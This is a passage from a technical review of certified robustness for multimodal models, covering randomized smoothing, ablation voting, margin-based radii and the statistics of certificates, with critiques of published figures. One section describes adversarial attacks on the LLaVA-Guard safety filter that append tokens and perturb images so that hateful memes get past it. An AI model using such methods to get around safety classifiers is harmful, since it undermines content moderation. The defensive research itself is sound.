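Step 2 is feasible even though an attacker could append any words. Under random replacement, only the number of altered tokens matters, so one representative change covers all others of the same size. The noisy texts also fall into groups according to how many tokens differ from the original and how many from the altered version, and every text in a group has the same ratio. Eight altered tokens give 45 groups. The tester can round t down at every stage so that numerical error never makes a certificate too strong.

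As a basic check, Delattre and colleagues applied the method to census records, which mix numbers with categories. When the attacker could change only the numbers, more than 30% of the records had certified predictions up to a radius of 1.9. When the attacker could also change two categories, no prediction was certified beyond a radius of 0.75.

### The safety filter

Their main test used LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that labels a text-image pair as safe or unsafe under a written policy. They used the Hateful Memes dataset to build test pairs that are harmful only in combination. They first dropped every meme whose text LLaVA-Guard flagged by itself. They then used an image-editing model to erase the words printed on each remaining picture, and kept the picture only if LLaVA-Guard labeled it safe without text. Finally, they kept only the pairs that LLaVA-Guard flagged when given both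 parts, which left 400 examples.

The attacker could append up to d tokens to the text and add a perturbation of bounded length to the image. The text noise replaced only appended tokens, with β = 0.25, so the meme's own words stayed intact. A denoising model cleaned each noisy image before it was passed to LLaVA-Guard. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies of the input and had at most a 1% chance of being false.

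For the comparison with single-stream certificates, Delattre and colleagues kept the 100 examples for which at least one method certified something.

| Method | Mean image radius | Mean number of appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image smoothing only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text smoothing only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Hybrid smoothing | 3.76 (with one appended token) | 3.07 |

The hybrid certificate's budgets are each about 6% smaller, but it covers an attacker that neither of the others covers. The two hybrid figures don't apply at the same time, though, because the radius of 3.76 allows only one appended token. The averages also exclude every meme that no method could certify. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 3.76 would cover changing every color value by about two and a half brightness steps, or turning four white pixels black.

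Without further tuning, the averages were similar on a second benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, at 3.62 tokens and a radius of 3.37. Just 7.5% of its 1,680 samples were harmful only in combination, so the certificate applied to few of them.

Certification falls quickly as the text budget grows. With σ = 0.5, 38% of the examples were certified against three appended tokens plus an image change of length 0.5. With five or more tokens, almost none were, even when the image was unchanged. After the attacker appends five tokens, a noisy copy contains none of them only if the noise replaces all five, which happens about once in a thousand copies. The certificate can rely only on those copies, so in the worst case the filter must flag more than 99.9% of copies before the attack. Establishing this from 10,000 copies requires at least 9,998 to be flagged.

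Replacing tokens more often allows a larger text budget but leaves fewer examples certified.

| β | Examples certified | Mean number of appended tokens | Mean image radius at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 2.29 | 4.99 |
| 0.25 | 71% | 3.07 | 3.21 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 4.00 | 3.24 |
| 1.0 | 41% | 8.00 | 4.57 |

In the last row, the noise replaces every appended token, so nothing the attacker wrote reaches the base model. Eight is just the largest budget tested. All four percentages are exact multiples of 1/17, which suggests that this comparison used 17 examples or a small multiple of 17.

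The results are much weaker if the attacker can change any token of the meme instead of appending new ones. The mean certified text budget falls from 3.07 tokens to 0.33, and it is only 1.02 with text smoothing and no image noise. The noise must now replace the meme's own words, and the average copy loses a quarter of them.

Part of this weakness comes from the task. One of the memes is captioned "Look how many people love you", and replacing "love" with "hate" can reverse the filter's decision. If the two versions need different labels, no filter can certify both against a one-token change.

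### An unsafe label from one copy in 10,000

The voting model calls a pair unsafe if the estimated share of copies flagged by the filter is above 0.000046, so a single flagged copy in 10,000 is enough. Delattre and colleagues took this threshold from earlier work on text. An ordinary vote would require the filter to flag more than half the copies.

The low threshold accounts for much of the certified radius. For a threshold τ, the image radius is σ × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). If the filter flags 99% of the copies of a harmful pair, the radius is 2.3σ with a majority vote, 4.7σ with a threshold of 1%, and 6.2σ with a threshold of 0.000046. Even if the filter flags all 10,000 copies, a majority vote can certify at most 3.31σ, compared with 7.22σ at a threshold of 0.000046. With σ = 1, the larger of the two noise levels plotted, a majority vote could not reach the mean radius of 3.76.

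They call the threshold conservative because an attacker has to make almost every noisy copy of harmful content look safe. The same threshold makes false alarms on harmless content more likely. If the base model wrongly flags one in 10,000 noisy copies of a harmless holiday photo, the voting model has a 63% chance of calling the photo unsafe. If the base model flags one in 1,000, the voting model will almost certainly block the photo.

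The paper does not measure how often the filter calls harmless pairs unsafe. Its certified results all concern pairs that LLaVA-Guard had already flagged. It states that Gaussian noise alone did not produce unsafe predictions, but gives no rate and reports no test on ordinary harmless pairs. A filter that called everything unsafe would have an unlimited certified radius on every harmful meme, so without a false-alarm rate, a reader can't tell how far the actual filter is from that one.

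The certificate also does not stop an attacker from getting harmless content blocked, since very few flagged copies are enough to block it. Certifying a safe label would require showing that the share of flagged copies stays below 0.000046. Even if none of 10,000 copies is flagged, the 99% confidence upper bound on that share is 0.00046, ten times too high.

The test with real attacks also depends on the threshold. Delattre and colleagues attacked 20 examples with a method that alternately adjusts the appended text and the image to make more noisy copies look safe. At the certified budget, it brought the safe share to about 74%, and with four extra tokens to 90%. Both are far from the 99.995% needed to change the label, so no certificate failed. But if the decision had rested on a majority, the attacks would have succeeded. (The paper also defines the 74% as the share of trials that crossed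 the threshold, which would contradict its own conclusion.)

They say that the choice of threshold doesn't affect the results qualitatively, because certification always becomes harder as the threshold rises, but this doesn't show how large the effect is. An operator could instead choose the threshold from data, by running the voting model on many harmless pairs and raising the threshold until the false alarm rate is acceptable. The same formulas would then give the certified budgets, which would probably be much smaller. The comparison with MMCert's sampling, which certified none of the memes, must have used a higher threshold, since the average flagged share there stayed hundreds of times above 0.000046.

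### Turning and moving the car ahead

When a car turns by ten degrees, thousands of pixels and LiDAR points change by large amounts, so the total change is far larger than any radius above. But the angle alone describes the whole change. *COMMIT* uses this to certify that a detector still finds the car ahead at any angle, or any distance, within a stated range.

The detector outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1 rather than a label, so the voting model returns the median score over noisy copies. The tester places a grid of angles 0.1 degrees apart across the range and draws 1,000 noisy copies at each one. Any angle in the range is close to a grid angle, and the picture and scan at the two angles differ by a small distance, which the Gaussian bound covers.

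Suppose that, after dividing each stream by its noise level and combining the two as above, the greatest possible difference is one standard deviation. Then the median score at any angle between grid angles is at least the 16th percentile of the scores at some grid angle. If the 16th percentile is above 0.8 at every grid angle, the median is above 0.8 throughout the range.

A second certificate covers the position of the detected box. The same argument gives a range for each of the box's seven coordinates. From these ranges, the tester computes the smallest possible overlap with the true box, as a fraction of the volume the two boxes cover together.

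The proof assumes that, between two neighboring grid angles, no two images differ by more than the images at those two angles. *COMMIT* describes this as hard to prove and supports it with plots of the differences between images at randomly chosen angles and distances. Unlike the certificates covered so far, this one therefore depends on an assumption tested on samples. It also needs an image and a scan rendered at every grid point, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real road.

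They tested four detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator. In 62 scenes a car turned by up to 30 degrees either way, and in 62 scenes a car was between 10 and 15 metres ahead. CLOCs and FocalsConv fuse camera and LiDAR, MonoCon uses only the camera, and SECOND uses only the LiDAR. All four found every car when nothing changed. The table gives the share of scenes with a certificate, either for a confidence above 0.8 or for a box overlap above one half.

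| Detector | Streams | Box, turn up to 20° | Box, turn up to 30° | Confidence, turn up to 30° | Box, 10 to 15 m | Confidence, 10 to 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 0% | 0% | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 69.4% | 53.2% | 50.0% | 48.4% | 61.3% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The paper reports that fusion improves certified box accuracy by 53.23 percentage points, but this is for CLOCs on turns of up to 30 degrees, where both single-sensor detectors score zero. On turns of up to 20 degrees, CLOCs scores 69.4%, about 31 points below the LiDAR-only detector's 100%. The 100% certified detection that the paper cites alongside the 53.23-point gain comes from a different model, FocalsConv, whose box accuracy is zero.

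A certified score of zero can also come from a loose proof. SECOND has no certified boxes for turns of up to 25 degrees, but it still placed 96.8% of boxes well at the worst angle the researchers found. At 30 degrees, the same search left SECOND with 54.8% and CLOCs with 98.4%, so fusion helps there by about 44 points in practice. In these scenes, the detector's fusion design matters at least as much as having a second sensor, since FocalsConv also uses both sensors and lost every box once the car could turn by 15 degrees.

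The scenes come from only 15 starting points, all in the simulated town used for training, so the percentages may not carry over to other roads. The certificate also doesn't apply to an attacker who corrupts only the camera, because the car's turn changes the camera and LiDAR streams consistently.

### Radii from the classification margin

All the certificates so far require many runs of the base model. Another approach derives a radius from a single run, for models that encode each stream separately and then use a final linear layer to combine the encoders' outputs into one score per class. The radius depends on the score margin, which is the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's, and on how fast an attacker can shrink that margin by changing the inputs.

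*Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, published at ICLR 2024, works this out for two streams. Each stream has a sensitivity s_i, the most by which its contribution to the score margin can change per unit of length in the input. It is the product of the encoder's own sensitivity and the weight that the final layer gives the stream. If the attacker changes only stream i, the margin shrinks by at most s_i times the length of the change, so the prediction is safe up to

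radius for stream i = score margin / s_i.

If the attacker can change both streams, the safe radius, measured as the combined length of the changes, is the score margin divided by √(s_1² + s_2²). The tester has to compute this radius for every rival class and take the smallest, since a lower-scoring class may have a smaller radius than the runner-up.

Suppose the score margin is 3, the sensitivity to audio is 4 and the sensitivity to video is 1. The prediction survives a video change of length up to 3 but an audio change of only up to 0.75. An attacker who can alter both streams needs a combined length of 0.73, so adding video to an attack on audio, the weaker stream, barely helps.

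Ordinary training tends to produce this imbalance because a network comes to rely on the stream that is easier to learn from and neglects the other. On Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips of actions that can be both seen and heard, an ordinary model classified 64.3% of clips correctly. An attack of length 1 on the video lowered accuracy to 61.6%, while an attack of the same length on the audio lowered it to 11.0%.

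Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training, proposed in the same paper, first widens the margin of the weaker stream and then adjusts the stream weights to enlarge the radius. With this procedure, accuracy was 75.8% without an attack, 68.2% under the video attack and 32.7% under the audio attack. Despite the procedure's name, these figures measure resistance to known attacks, not certified accuracy.

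*SAGG*, from 2026, derives a similar formula for any number of streams:

radius for stream i = score margin / (2 × L_i).

L_i limits how fast any single class's score can change with stream i. The factor of two appears because the attack may lower the correct class's score and raise the rival's at the same time. The 2024 formula bounds the gap between the two scores directly, so it has no factor of two. *SAGG* also gives a radius for an attacker who changes every stream by the same length, but dividing the score margin by twice the sum of the L_i is simpler and gives a valid radius that is at least as large.

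Both formulas are proved, but a radius computed from them is guaranteed only if the sensitivities are upper bounds over every input the attacker could produce. If the true sensitivity is twice the value in the formula, the actual safe radius may be half the stated one.

The 2024 paper notes that these constants take a lot of computation, but it doesn't explain how it obtained its values or whether they are upper limits. *SAGG* does explain how it obtained its values, which are estimates. It computes how strongly each encoder stretches small changes around inputs from the validation set, using power iteration, an algorithm that approaches the largest stretch from below. An encoder can be nearly flat at every tested input but steep a short distance away, and this method wouldn't detect the steep region.

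*SAGG* reports a mean "certified" radius of 0.185, against 0.126 and 0.073 for two other training methods. This is therefore evidence that its models are less sensitive, but not a certificate. The radius is also small. On a video frame of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.185 could move about 2,200 of the 150,528 values by one brightness step.

Multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a change in its input gives a true upper limit on how much the output can change, but for deep networks the product is usually so large that the radius becomes useless. Smoothing avoids this problem. A lemma in the *COMMIT* proof covers any base model with a bounded score. If the score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged over noisy copies of the input, Φ⁻¹ of that average changes by at most 1/σ per unit of length of the change to the input. This limit is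 exact and depends only on the noise, so it can be used for a network of any size, as long as the designer can run the network on thousands of copies of each input.

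## Estimating the votes and reading the result

The theorems assume the vote shares are known, but most voting models, including the emotion model of Wang and colleagues, have too many possible copies to count the votes exactly. The tester therefore estimates the shares from a random sample of N copies, so the certificate holds only with a stated probability.

Votes over whole streams and the partition method of Hammoudeh and Lowd are exact, because the tester can run every copy or every model. The tester can also run every copy in a variant of ablation that Hammoudeh and Lowd describe for stickers of one known shape, because the number of copies grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

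For a sampled certificate, the stated probability, 1 − α, describes the procedure and doesn't apply to an individual estimate after the fact, as Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. With α = 0.001, the procedure wrongly certifies a given input in at most one run in 1,000, so a tester who certifies 1,000 inputs should allow for about one false certificate. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy, but found the difference from the exact figures negligible when α is small. Levine and Feizi allowed an error of 5%, then repeated their digit and ImageNet certifications with 0.1% and ten times as many copies. The median certificates did not change.

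### From counted votes to a certificate

MMCert's procedure for a single label runs as follows.

1. Fix N and α before drawing any copies.
2. Draw N partial copies at random, run the base model on each, and count the votes for every label.
3. Call the leading label A and the runner-up B, with N_A and N_B votes.
4. Compute a lower bound on A's true share and an upper bound on B's, each with error probability α/C, where C is the number of classes.
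5. Subtract the upper bound from the lower one. This is the margin that the sample proves.
6. Certify the label if the proved margin is at least 2Δ for the chosen budget, and otherwise decline.

Step 4 uses Clopper–Pearson bounds (1934). The lower bound is the smallest true share at which the probability of getting N_A or more votes exceeds α/C. Suppose all 100 copies give the same label, with seven classes and α = 0.001, so that α/C is one in 7,000. A label with a true share of 90% would win all 100 votes in about one of every 38,000 samples of 100 copies, so the tester can rule out 90%. At 91.5% this would happen about once in 7,000 samples, so the lower bound is 91.5%. By the same reasoning, a label with no votes could have a true share of up to 8.5%. The proved margin is therefore 0.83, compared with an observed margin of 1.

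In general, the two bounds are

lower bound for A = Beta(α/C; N_A, N − N_A + 1)

upper bound for B = Beta(1 − α/C; N_B + 1, N − N_B),

where Beta(q; a, b) is the value below which a fraction q of the beta distribution with shape parameters a and b lies. If 97 copies vote "happy" and three vote "calm", the bounds are 0.855 and 0.145. The proved margin of 0.71 certifies seven altered elements in each stream, which needs 0.70, but not eight, which needs 0.78.

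The upper bound printed in the MMCert paper has shape parameters N_B and N − N_B + 1 instead. These give the correct bound for a runner-up with one vote fewer, so the result is too low. For a runner-up with one vote in 100, the printed formula gives 0.085 and the standard one gives 0.108. If the runner-up has no votes, the first parameter is zero and the formula is undefined. A program that used zero as the bound in that case would give a unanimous vote of 100 a margin of 0.915 and certify nine altered elements in each stream, when the sample supports only eight.

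The division by C is needed because the tester picks A and B after seeing the votes. Bounding all seven labels at once, each with a seventh of the permitted error, keeps the result valid whichever labels lead.

Cohen and colleagues avoid the division by sampling twice. They use a small first sample to pick the label and a fresh, larger one to bound its share of the votes, and they assume that each rival holds all the remaining votes. With 100 copies in the second sample, a unanimous vote proves a margin of 0.87, enough for nine altered elements in each stream. This method proves a smaller margin than separate bounds do when the remaining votes are spread over several labels. If one label has 70% and six others have 5% each, a large sample proves a margin of about 0.65 with separate bounds but only 0.40 with this method.

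Clopper–Pearson bounds are slightly conservative because a count of votes can take only N + 1 values. Voráček proved that using one extra random number to compute the bounds makes the error probability exactly α, and that no valid interval is tighter. The improvement is largest for nearly unanimous votes, but still modest. For the unanimous vote of 100, a random number near the middle of its range raises the lower bound from 0.915 to 0.922.

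### The ceiling that the sample size sets

The number of copies, N, limits the size of attack that can be certified, however good the base model is. The table gives the largest attack on the emotion model that a unanimous vote can certify, with α = 0.001. The pooled column is for Wang and colleagues' pooled baseline, which they certified by Levine and Feizi's original procedure, with two samples.

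| Copies | Margin proved, MMCert | Most altered elements per stream, MMCert | Most altered elements per stream, pooled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.831 | 8 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.982 | 10 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 11 | 8 |
| No limit | 1 | 11 | 9 |

Wang and colleagues used 100 copies throughout. With that many, the pooled baseline would have scored its reported 0% at eight altered elements in each stream even if every vote had been unanimous. With 168 copies, a unanimous vote would have certified a clip. With 1,000 copies, the baseline could have certified any clip on which about 98% of the copies agreed, but the published figures don't show how many clips would have qualified.

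MMCert's own 0% at ten altered elements has the same cause. Certifying robustness to ten requires a margin of 0.93, which 100 copies cannot reach whatever the base model predicts. With 1,000 copies, 984 matching votes would suffice.

A larger sample also lowers the share of votes needed at smaller budgets. To certify eight altered elements in each stream when all the other votes go to one rival, the leading label needs 99 votes of 100, about 925 of 1,000, or about 9,010 of 10,000. If the vote shares were known exactly, it would need 89%. Wang and colleagues found that certified accuracy on the emotion task rises with N, while the computation grows in proportion.

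The road model has 465,750 pixels to certify together, so the first pixel in the Holm–Bonferroni list must pass at an error probability of 0.001/465,750. With standard bounds and 100 copies, even a pixel that gets the same label in every copy can then be certified against at most 17 altered pixels in each image, although the theorem allows 31.

The number of copies also limits the radius that Gaussian smoothing can certify. If every copy gets the same label, the largest certifiable radius at α = 0.001 is 1.5σ with 100 copies, 2.5σ with 1,000, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000. This limit is why curves of certified accuracy fall gradually and then drop suddenly to zero. Cohen and colleagues explain that the drop comes at the radius where even a unanimous sample is too small to certify the prediction, so it does not show that the model becomes fragile there.

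### What a certificate costs

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Delattre and colleagues used 10,000 copies on an H100, a data-centre processor, but their base model was a vision-language model.

| Method for the safety filter | Time per input | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Image smoothing only | about 156 s | One image radius |
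| Hybrid smoothing, default | about 500 s | Image radius for each of several text budgets |
| Hybrid smoothing, faster attention code | about 350 s | Same as default |
| Hybrid smoothing, one-shot | about 44 s | Mean radius falls from 2.07 to 1.55, mean text budget from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens |

Nearly all of this time goes into running the filter. Calculating the worst case adds less than a second. The one-shot variant, with the text budget capped at eight tokens, is more than ten times faster than the default, but its radius is about a quarter smaller. Partition methods are much faster, taking 7.3 milliseconds for a small photograph.

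Stopping early also saves computation. With a fixed N, the tester uses all 100,000 copies even on an input whose first ten votes show that certification is hopeless. But checking the bounds after every copy and stopping when they look good breaks the guarantee, because each check is another chance for the bounds to miss the true share. Voráček solves this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true share at once with probability 1 − α.

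The first of his two constructions recalculates the Clopper–Pearson bounds only when the number of copies has doubled, and gives the k-th check a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of the permitted error α. These fractions add up to one, so the total error is at most α.

The second method uses an imaginary gambler who bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if the true share were, say, 89%. If the true share is 89%, the gambler has at most a 0.1% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 1,000, so if that happens, the tester can rule out 89%. The same bets can test every possible share, so one game gives the whole interval.

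On CIFAR-10, the betting method needed 531 copies on average to decide whether a prediction was robust at a radius of 0.5, and 2,130 at a radius of 2. An earlier adaptive method needed 1,976 and 4,623. This reduction applies only when testing a radius chosen in advance. Estimating the leading label's share to within an interval of width 0.01 still took about 200,000 copies. Delattre and colleagues leave early stopping for their filter to future work.

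*Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) addresses the same computational burden by estimating how the bound shrinks as N decreases. Because the Clopper–Pearson bound has no closed formula, the paper uses the normal approximation to the binomial distribution. This approximation is useful for planning an experiment, but the certificate itself should use the Clopper–Pearson bound. The simplest normal interval has zero width after a unanimous vote, so it would put the true share at 100% however small the sample.

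### A car that must answer in time

If a car needs a new answer every tenth of a second, the main obstacle to certifying every frame is computing time. The one-shot certificate for the safety filter would be 440 times too slow, and the default one 5,000 times too slow. False certificates are easier to reduce. At α = 0.001 and ten frames a second, the procedure could issue up to 36 an hour. Cutting that to one in 1,000 hours requires only about 2.2 times as many copies for the same bound on a unanimous vote, because the bound depends on the logarithm of α.

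The developer can measure certified accuracy before release, so the car only has to take the vote while it drives. With 10,000 copies for each of 240 test clips, the measurement would take 2.4 million runs of the base model. Cohen and colleagues' voting model took 0.15 seconds to label a photograph using 100 copies. The copies are independent, so a car could also divide them among several processors.

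The developer's proof covers the ideal vote, but the car computes a vote over 100 copies. An attack within the budget can push the ideal vote close to a tie, and the car's vote may then go the wrong way or end in an abstention.

Cohen and colleagues suggest closing the gap by certifying only when the label would keep a minimum lead under attack. If the label must keep 60% of the votes, a vote over 100 fresh copies fails to give it a majority at most 2.7% of the time. In the emotion example, with 1,000 copies for certification, this requirement lowers the largest certifiable attack from ten altered elements in each stream to eight. The car must also draw its copies unpredictably, because an attacker who knows which 100 copies it will use can alter the elements that appear in the most of them.

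Exact voting has no such gap, because the car runs the same vote that the developer certified. A vote over five sensor streams takes five runs of a network, so it is unlikely to be too slow. The partition timings are also encouraging, but they come from small inputs such as 32-by-32-pixel images, and a network that labels every pixel of a road scene would take far longer per run.

### Errors to look for in a published certificate

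Some of these errors invalidate the proof, and others leave it intact but make the result look better than it is.

- **The same copies choose the label and bound its share, with no correction.** With seven classes, the guaranteed error rate then rises from 0.1% to as much as 0.7%. Either fresh copies for the bound or a division by the number of classes repairs this. Wang and colleagues use one sample and divide.
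- **The claimed margin is more than the sample can prove.** With one sample and a correction for C classes, N copies can never prove a margin above 2(α/C)^(1/N) − 1. A reader can check a paper's largest certified budget against this in a minute.
- **The tester drew more copies after an input failed.** Ten independent attempts at α = 0.001 carry a total error of up to 1%. Voráček notes that the first attempt has already spent the permitted error, and a confidence sequence is the proper way to continue.
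- **Abstentions are missing from the denominator.** With five pixels kept, Levine and Feizi's digit classifier was right on 32.3% of images and abstained on 5.7%. Dropping the abstentions would raise the accuracy to 34.3%.
- **The average covers certified inputs only.** On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi report a median certificate of 16 pixels over all test images, and 33 over the 61% that they certified for the correct class. The choice can even reverse a ranking. The model that keeps 500 pixels has a median of 63 pixels over its correctly certified images, the best of the three they tested, but a median of 0 over all images, the worst.
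- **The test subset consists of inputs on which certification works.** Delattre and colleagues' comparison covers only 100 of their 400 memes for this reason, as they state openly. If no method certified any of the other 300, the hybrid averages over the full set would be 0.77 tokens and a radius of 0.94, instead of 3.07 and 3.76.
- **The methods compared had different sample sizes or error rates.** Levine and Feizi reran their certificates with a rival's settings before comparing the two. Even with equal settings, a 0% score needs a second look, because the sample may have been too small for that method to certify anything.

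## Measuring the loss of accuracy on unattacked inputs

A voting model makes more mistakes than an undefended network on unattacked inputs, because its base model works from partial or noisy copies. The designer influences the size of this loss through the kept count. If each copy keeps less of the input, an attacker's changes reach fewer copies, so the same vote margin certifies a larger budget. But the base model then has less information, so its votes are more often wrong or split.

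### Choosing the kept count

In 2019 Levine and Feizi measured both effects on the MNIST digits. The share of votes needed follows from their theorem.

| Pixels kept | Accuracy of the vote | Votes needed to certify eight altered pixels | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | 55% | none |
| 20 | 90.3% | 69% | 3 pixels |
| 45 | 96.7% | 88% | 8 pixels |
| 100 | 98.8% | impossible | 4 pixels |

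An undefended network gets 99.1% of these digits right. When each copy keeps five pixels, a label needs only 55% of the votes to be certified against eight altered pixels, but the vote gets fewer than a third of the digits right. When each copy keeps 100 pixels, accuracy is almost as high as the undefended network's, but at least one of the eight altered pixels appears in two thirds of the copies.

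Accuracy and the certificate both improve as the number of pixels kept rises to 45, so keeping fewer has no benefit. Above 45, any further gain in accuracy reduces the number of certified pixels. The medians also imply that roughly 58% to 60% of the median image's copies voted for the right digit with 20 pixels kept, compared with roughly 88% to 91% with 45 kept.

On colour photographs the loss is larger.

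| Dataset | Undefended accuracy | Pixels kept | Accuracy of the vote | Loss, in points | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | 93.0% | 25 | 68.4% | 25 | 6 pixels |
| | | 75 | 78.3% | 15 | 7 pixels |
| | | 150 | 85.2% | 8 | 4 pixels |
| ImageNet (50,176 pixels) | 76.2% | 500 | 52.8% | 23 | 0 pixels |
| | | 1,000 | 61.0% | 15 | 16 pixels |
| | | 2,000 | 62.5% | 14 | 11 pixels |

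Levine and Feizi explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and the digits by noting that CIFAR-10 photographs are small and visually complex, so each pixel carries a lot of the information about the label. Doubling the number of pixels kept on CIFAR-10 from 75 to 150 raises accuracy by seven points but reduces the number of certified pixels by three.

The loss of accuracy on ImageNet is spread unevenly across photographs. Voting can certify at most 69 altered pixels when each copy keeps 500 pixels, 34 when it keeps 1,000 and 17 when it keeps 2,000. Among the photographs that the vote classified correctly, the median certificates were 63, 33 and 16. So for at least half of these photographs, the model gave the correct class to about 97% or more of the copies, although each copy showed only 1% to 4% of the picture. Voting does not reduce accuracy on such photographs, and the loss comes from the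 others.

These figures come from old networks, and a current image model would probably be more accurate both with and without voting. Later defenses have reduced the loss of accuracy on unattacked inputs, as Hammoudeh and Lowd's partition method did on CIFAR-10.

### Where the accuracy goes

Voting across partial copies of an input recovers some of the accuracy lost on single copies. On CIFAR-10 with 25 pixels kept in each copy, the base model classified 57.7% of single copies correctly, while the vote classified 68.4% of images correctly. With 150 pixels kept, the figures were 83.2% and 85.2%. Different copies contain different parts of the picture, so some of their errors cancel out. A developer who tests the base model on one partial copy per input will therefore overestimate the loss.

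Another part of the loss comes from training. With 75 pixels kept, the CIFAR-10 base model labelled 99.3% of its training copies correctly but only 74.1% of copies of new images. It had memorized the training images, which surprised Levine and Feizi because the same copy almost never appears twice. A larger network reached 75.2% on new images. Missing pixels alone would have lowered accuracy on the training copies too, so better training or more data could probably recover some of the loss.

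How the missing values are marked also matters. A rival method from 2019 filled the gaps with random colours, so the base model couldn't tell real pixels from invented ones. Levine and Feizi compared the two approaches for images of ImageNet size, keeping about a tenth of the values and assuming, for simplicity, that every possible image is equally likely. They found that a copy with marked gaps carries 116,168 bits of information about the original, and one with random filling about 50,590. On MNIST, the median certificate was eight pixels with marked gaps and four with random filling. Filling the gaps with a uniform average grey lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the network can still mostly recognize which pixels are missing. A designer who drops a whole microphone stream should likewise avoid replacing it with random sound.

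### MMCert's missing baseline

Wang and colleagues plot the accuracy of their voting models on unattacked inputs, but they don't give the accuracy of the same networks without the defense. They report that certified accuracy on the emotion task stays above 60% when the attacker deletes ten elements from each stream. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy on unattacked inputs, so the voting model must classify more than 60% of unattacked clips correctly.

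The closest available comparison is the 81.6% accuracy that Chumachenko and colleagues report for the fusion network on complete clips, which suggests a loss of at most about 21 points. The real loss could be larger or smaller, because they averaged over five splits of the actors, while Wang and colleagues describe only one.

Wang and colleagues matched pooled ablation to MMCert in clean accuracy, which makes the comparison between the two defenses fair. But a developer who has no defense yet can't tell from it how much accuracy they would lose by adding either one.

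### When the label depends on a combination

The loss of accuracy on unattacked inputs is smallest when the evidence is repeated, such as an angry face that appears across 108 video frames, and largest when it isn't, as in hateful memes.

Delattre and colleagues' subsampling test certified none of about 100 memes. For each meme, they also measured the share of 10,000 partial copies that the safety filter still flagged.

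| Share of text tokens and image patches kept | Mean share of copies flagged | Memes certified |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 100 of 100 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.056 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.033 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.018 | 0 |

With smaller image patches, the flagged share at 50% fell further, to 0.039. Delattre and colleagues explain that a copy must keep every necessary cue to be flagged, and the chances of keeping each one multiply. If a meme had three such cues, a copy that keeps half of the input would contain all three about one time in eight, which is close to the measured 0.12. But for copies that keep a fifth, the same calculation gives 0.008, and the measured figure is seven times higher. Some memes may depend on fewer cues, or the filter may flag some fragments for unrelated reasons.

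The test also puts subsampling at a greater disadvantage than MMCert's own procedure would. Wang and colleagues train the base model on partial copies, but Delattre and colleagues describe no such training for LLaVA-Guard. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore occur because the filter wasn't trained on partial copies. Such training could reduce that part of the drop, but it couldn't restore a decisive word missing from a copy.

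### What noise costs the safety filter

Noise disturbs the evidence without removing most of it, so it can reduce accuracy less than subsampling does. Delattre and colleagues measured how many of the harmful pairs their smoothed filter still catches, for image noise of size σ and a probability β of replacing each exposed text token. They applied the text noise either to the whole text or only to the positions after it, where an attacker might append text.

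| Text exposed to noise | Image noise σ | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 0 | 100% | 75.7% | 32.4% | 3.8% |
| Whole text | 0.5 | 91.9% | 74.8% | 33.8% | 2.9% |
| Whole text | 1.0 | 88.6% | 68.1% | 32.9% | 2.4% |
| Appended positions only | 0 | 100% | 100% | 94.9% | 88.8% |
| Appended positions only | 0.5 | 95.3% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 88.4% |
| Appended positions only | 1.0 | 91.9% | 91.9% | 91.0% | 85.0% |

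Replacing a quarter of a meme's own words makes the filter miss two thirds of the harmful pairs. Replacing a quarter of the appended positions, the setting used for most of the hybrid certificates, lowers accuracy by 6 to 9 points when combined with image noise. Image noise alone lowers accuracy relatively little, partly because a denoising model cleans each picture before it reaches the filter.

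The first column is 100% because the researchers kept only pairs that the unsmoothed filter had flagged. The table therefore gives the share of these pairs that the filter still flags after smoothing, and does not measure false alarms. The two halves of the table also seem to cover different sets of memes, since the percentages fit 210 memes in the upper half and 233 in the lower. One meme would then be worth about half a point, so the apparent gain from 95.3% to 95.7% would be a single meme.

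### Models with one true stream out of three

Voting over whole streams requires the base model to answer from a few streams, or only one. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* gives some idea of how well general-purpose models do this. Its test items cover 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog, each recognizable from the video, the sound and a written description. The model answers a factual question about the object by choosing one of four answers or declining. The table gives the accuracy of ten models on computer-generated clips, with some of the streams replaced.

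| Streams that still show the right object | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 90.0% | 85.5% to 96.5% |
| Video and text | 89.3% | 85.5% to 96.4% |
| Audio and text | 83.9% | 78.0% to 92.8% |
| Video and audio | 70.5% | 62.0% to 83.7% |
| Text only | 79.6% | 73.7% to 90.7% |
| Video only | 68.7% | 59.2% to 83.5% |
| Audio only | 36.4% | 10.2% to 51.4% |

People recognized the object from any single stream 93% to 95% of the time, so each stream contains nearly all the evidence. The models mostly follow the text and make little use of the sound.

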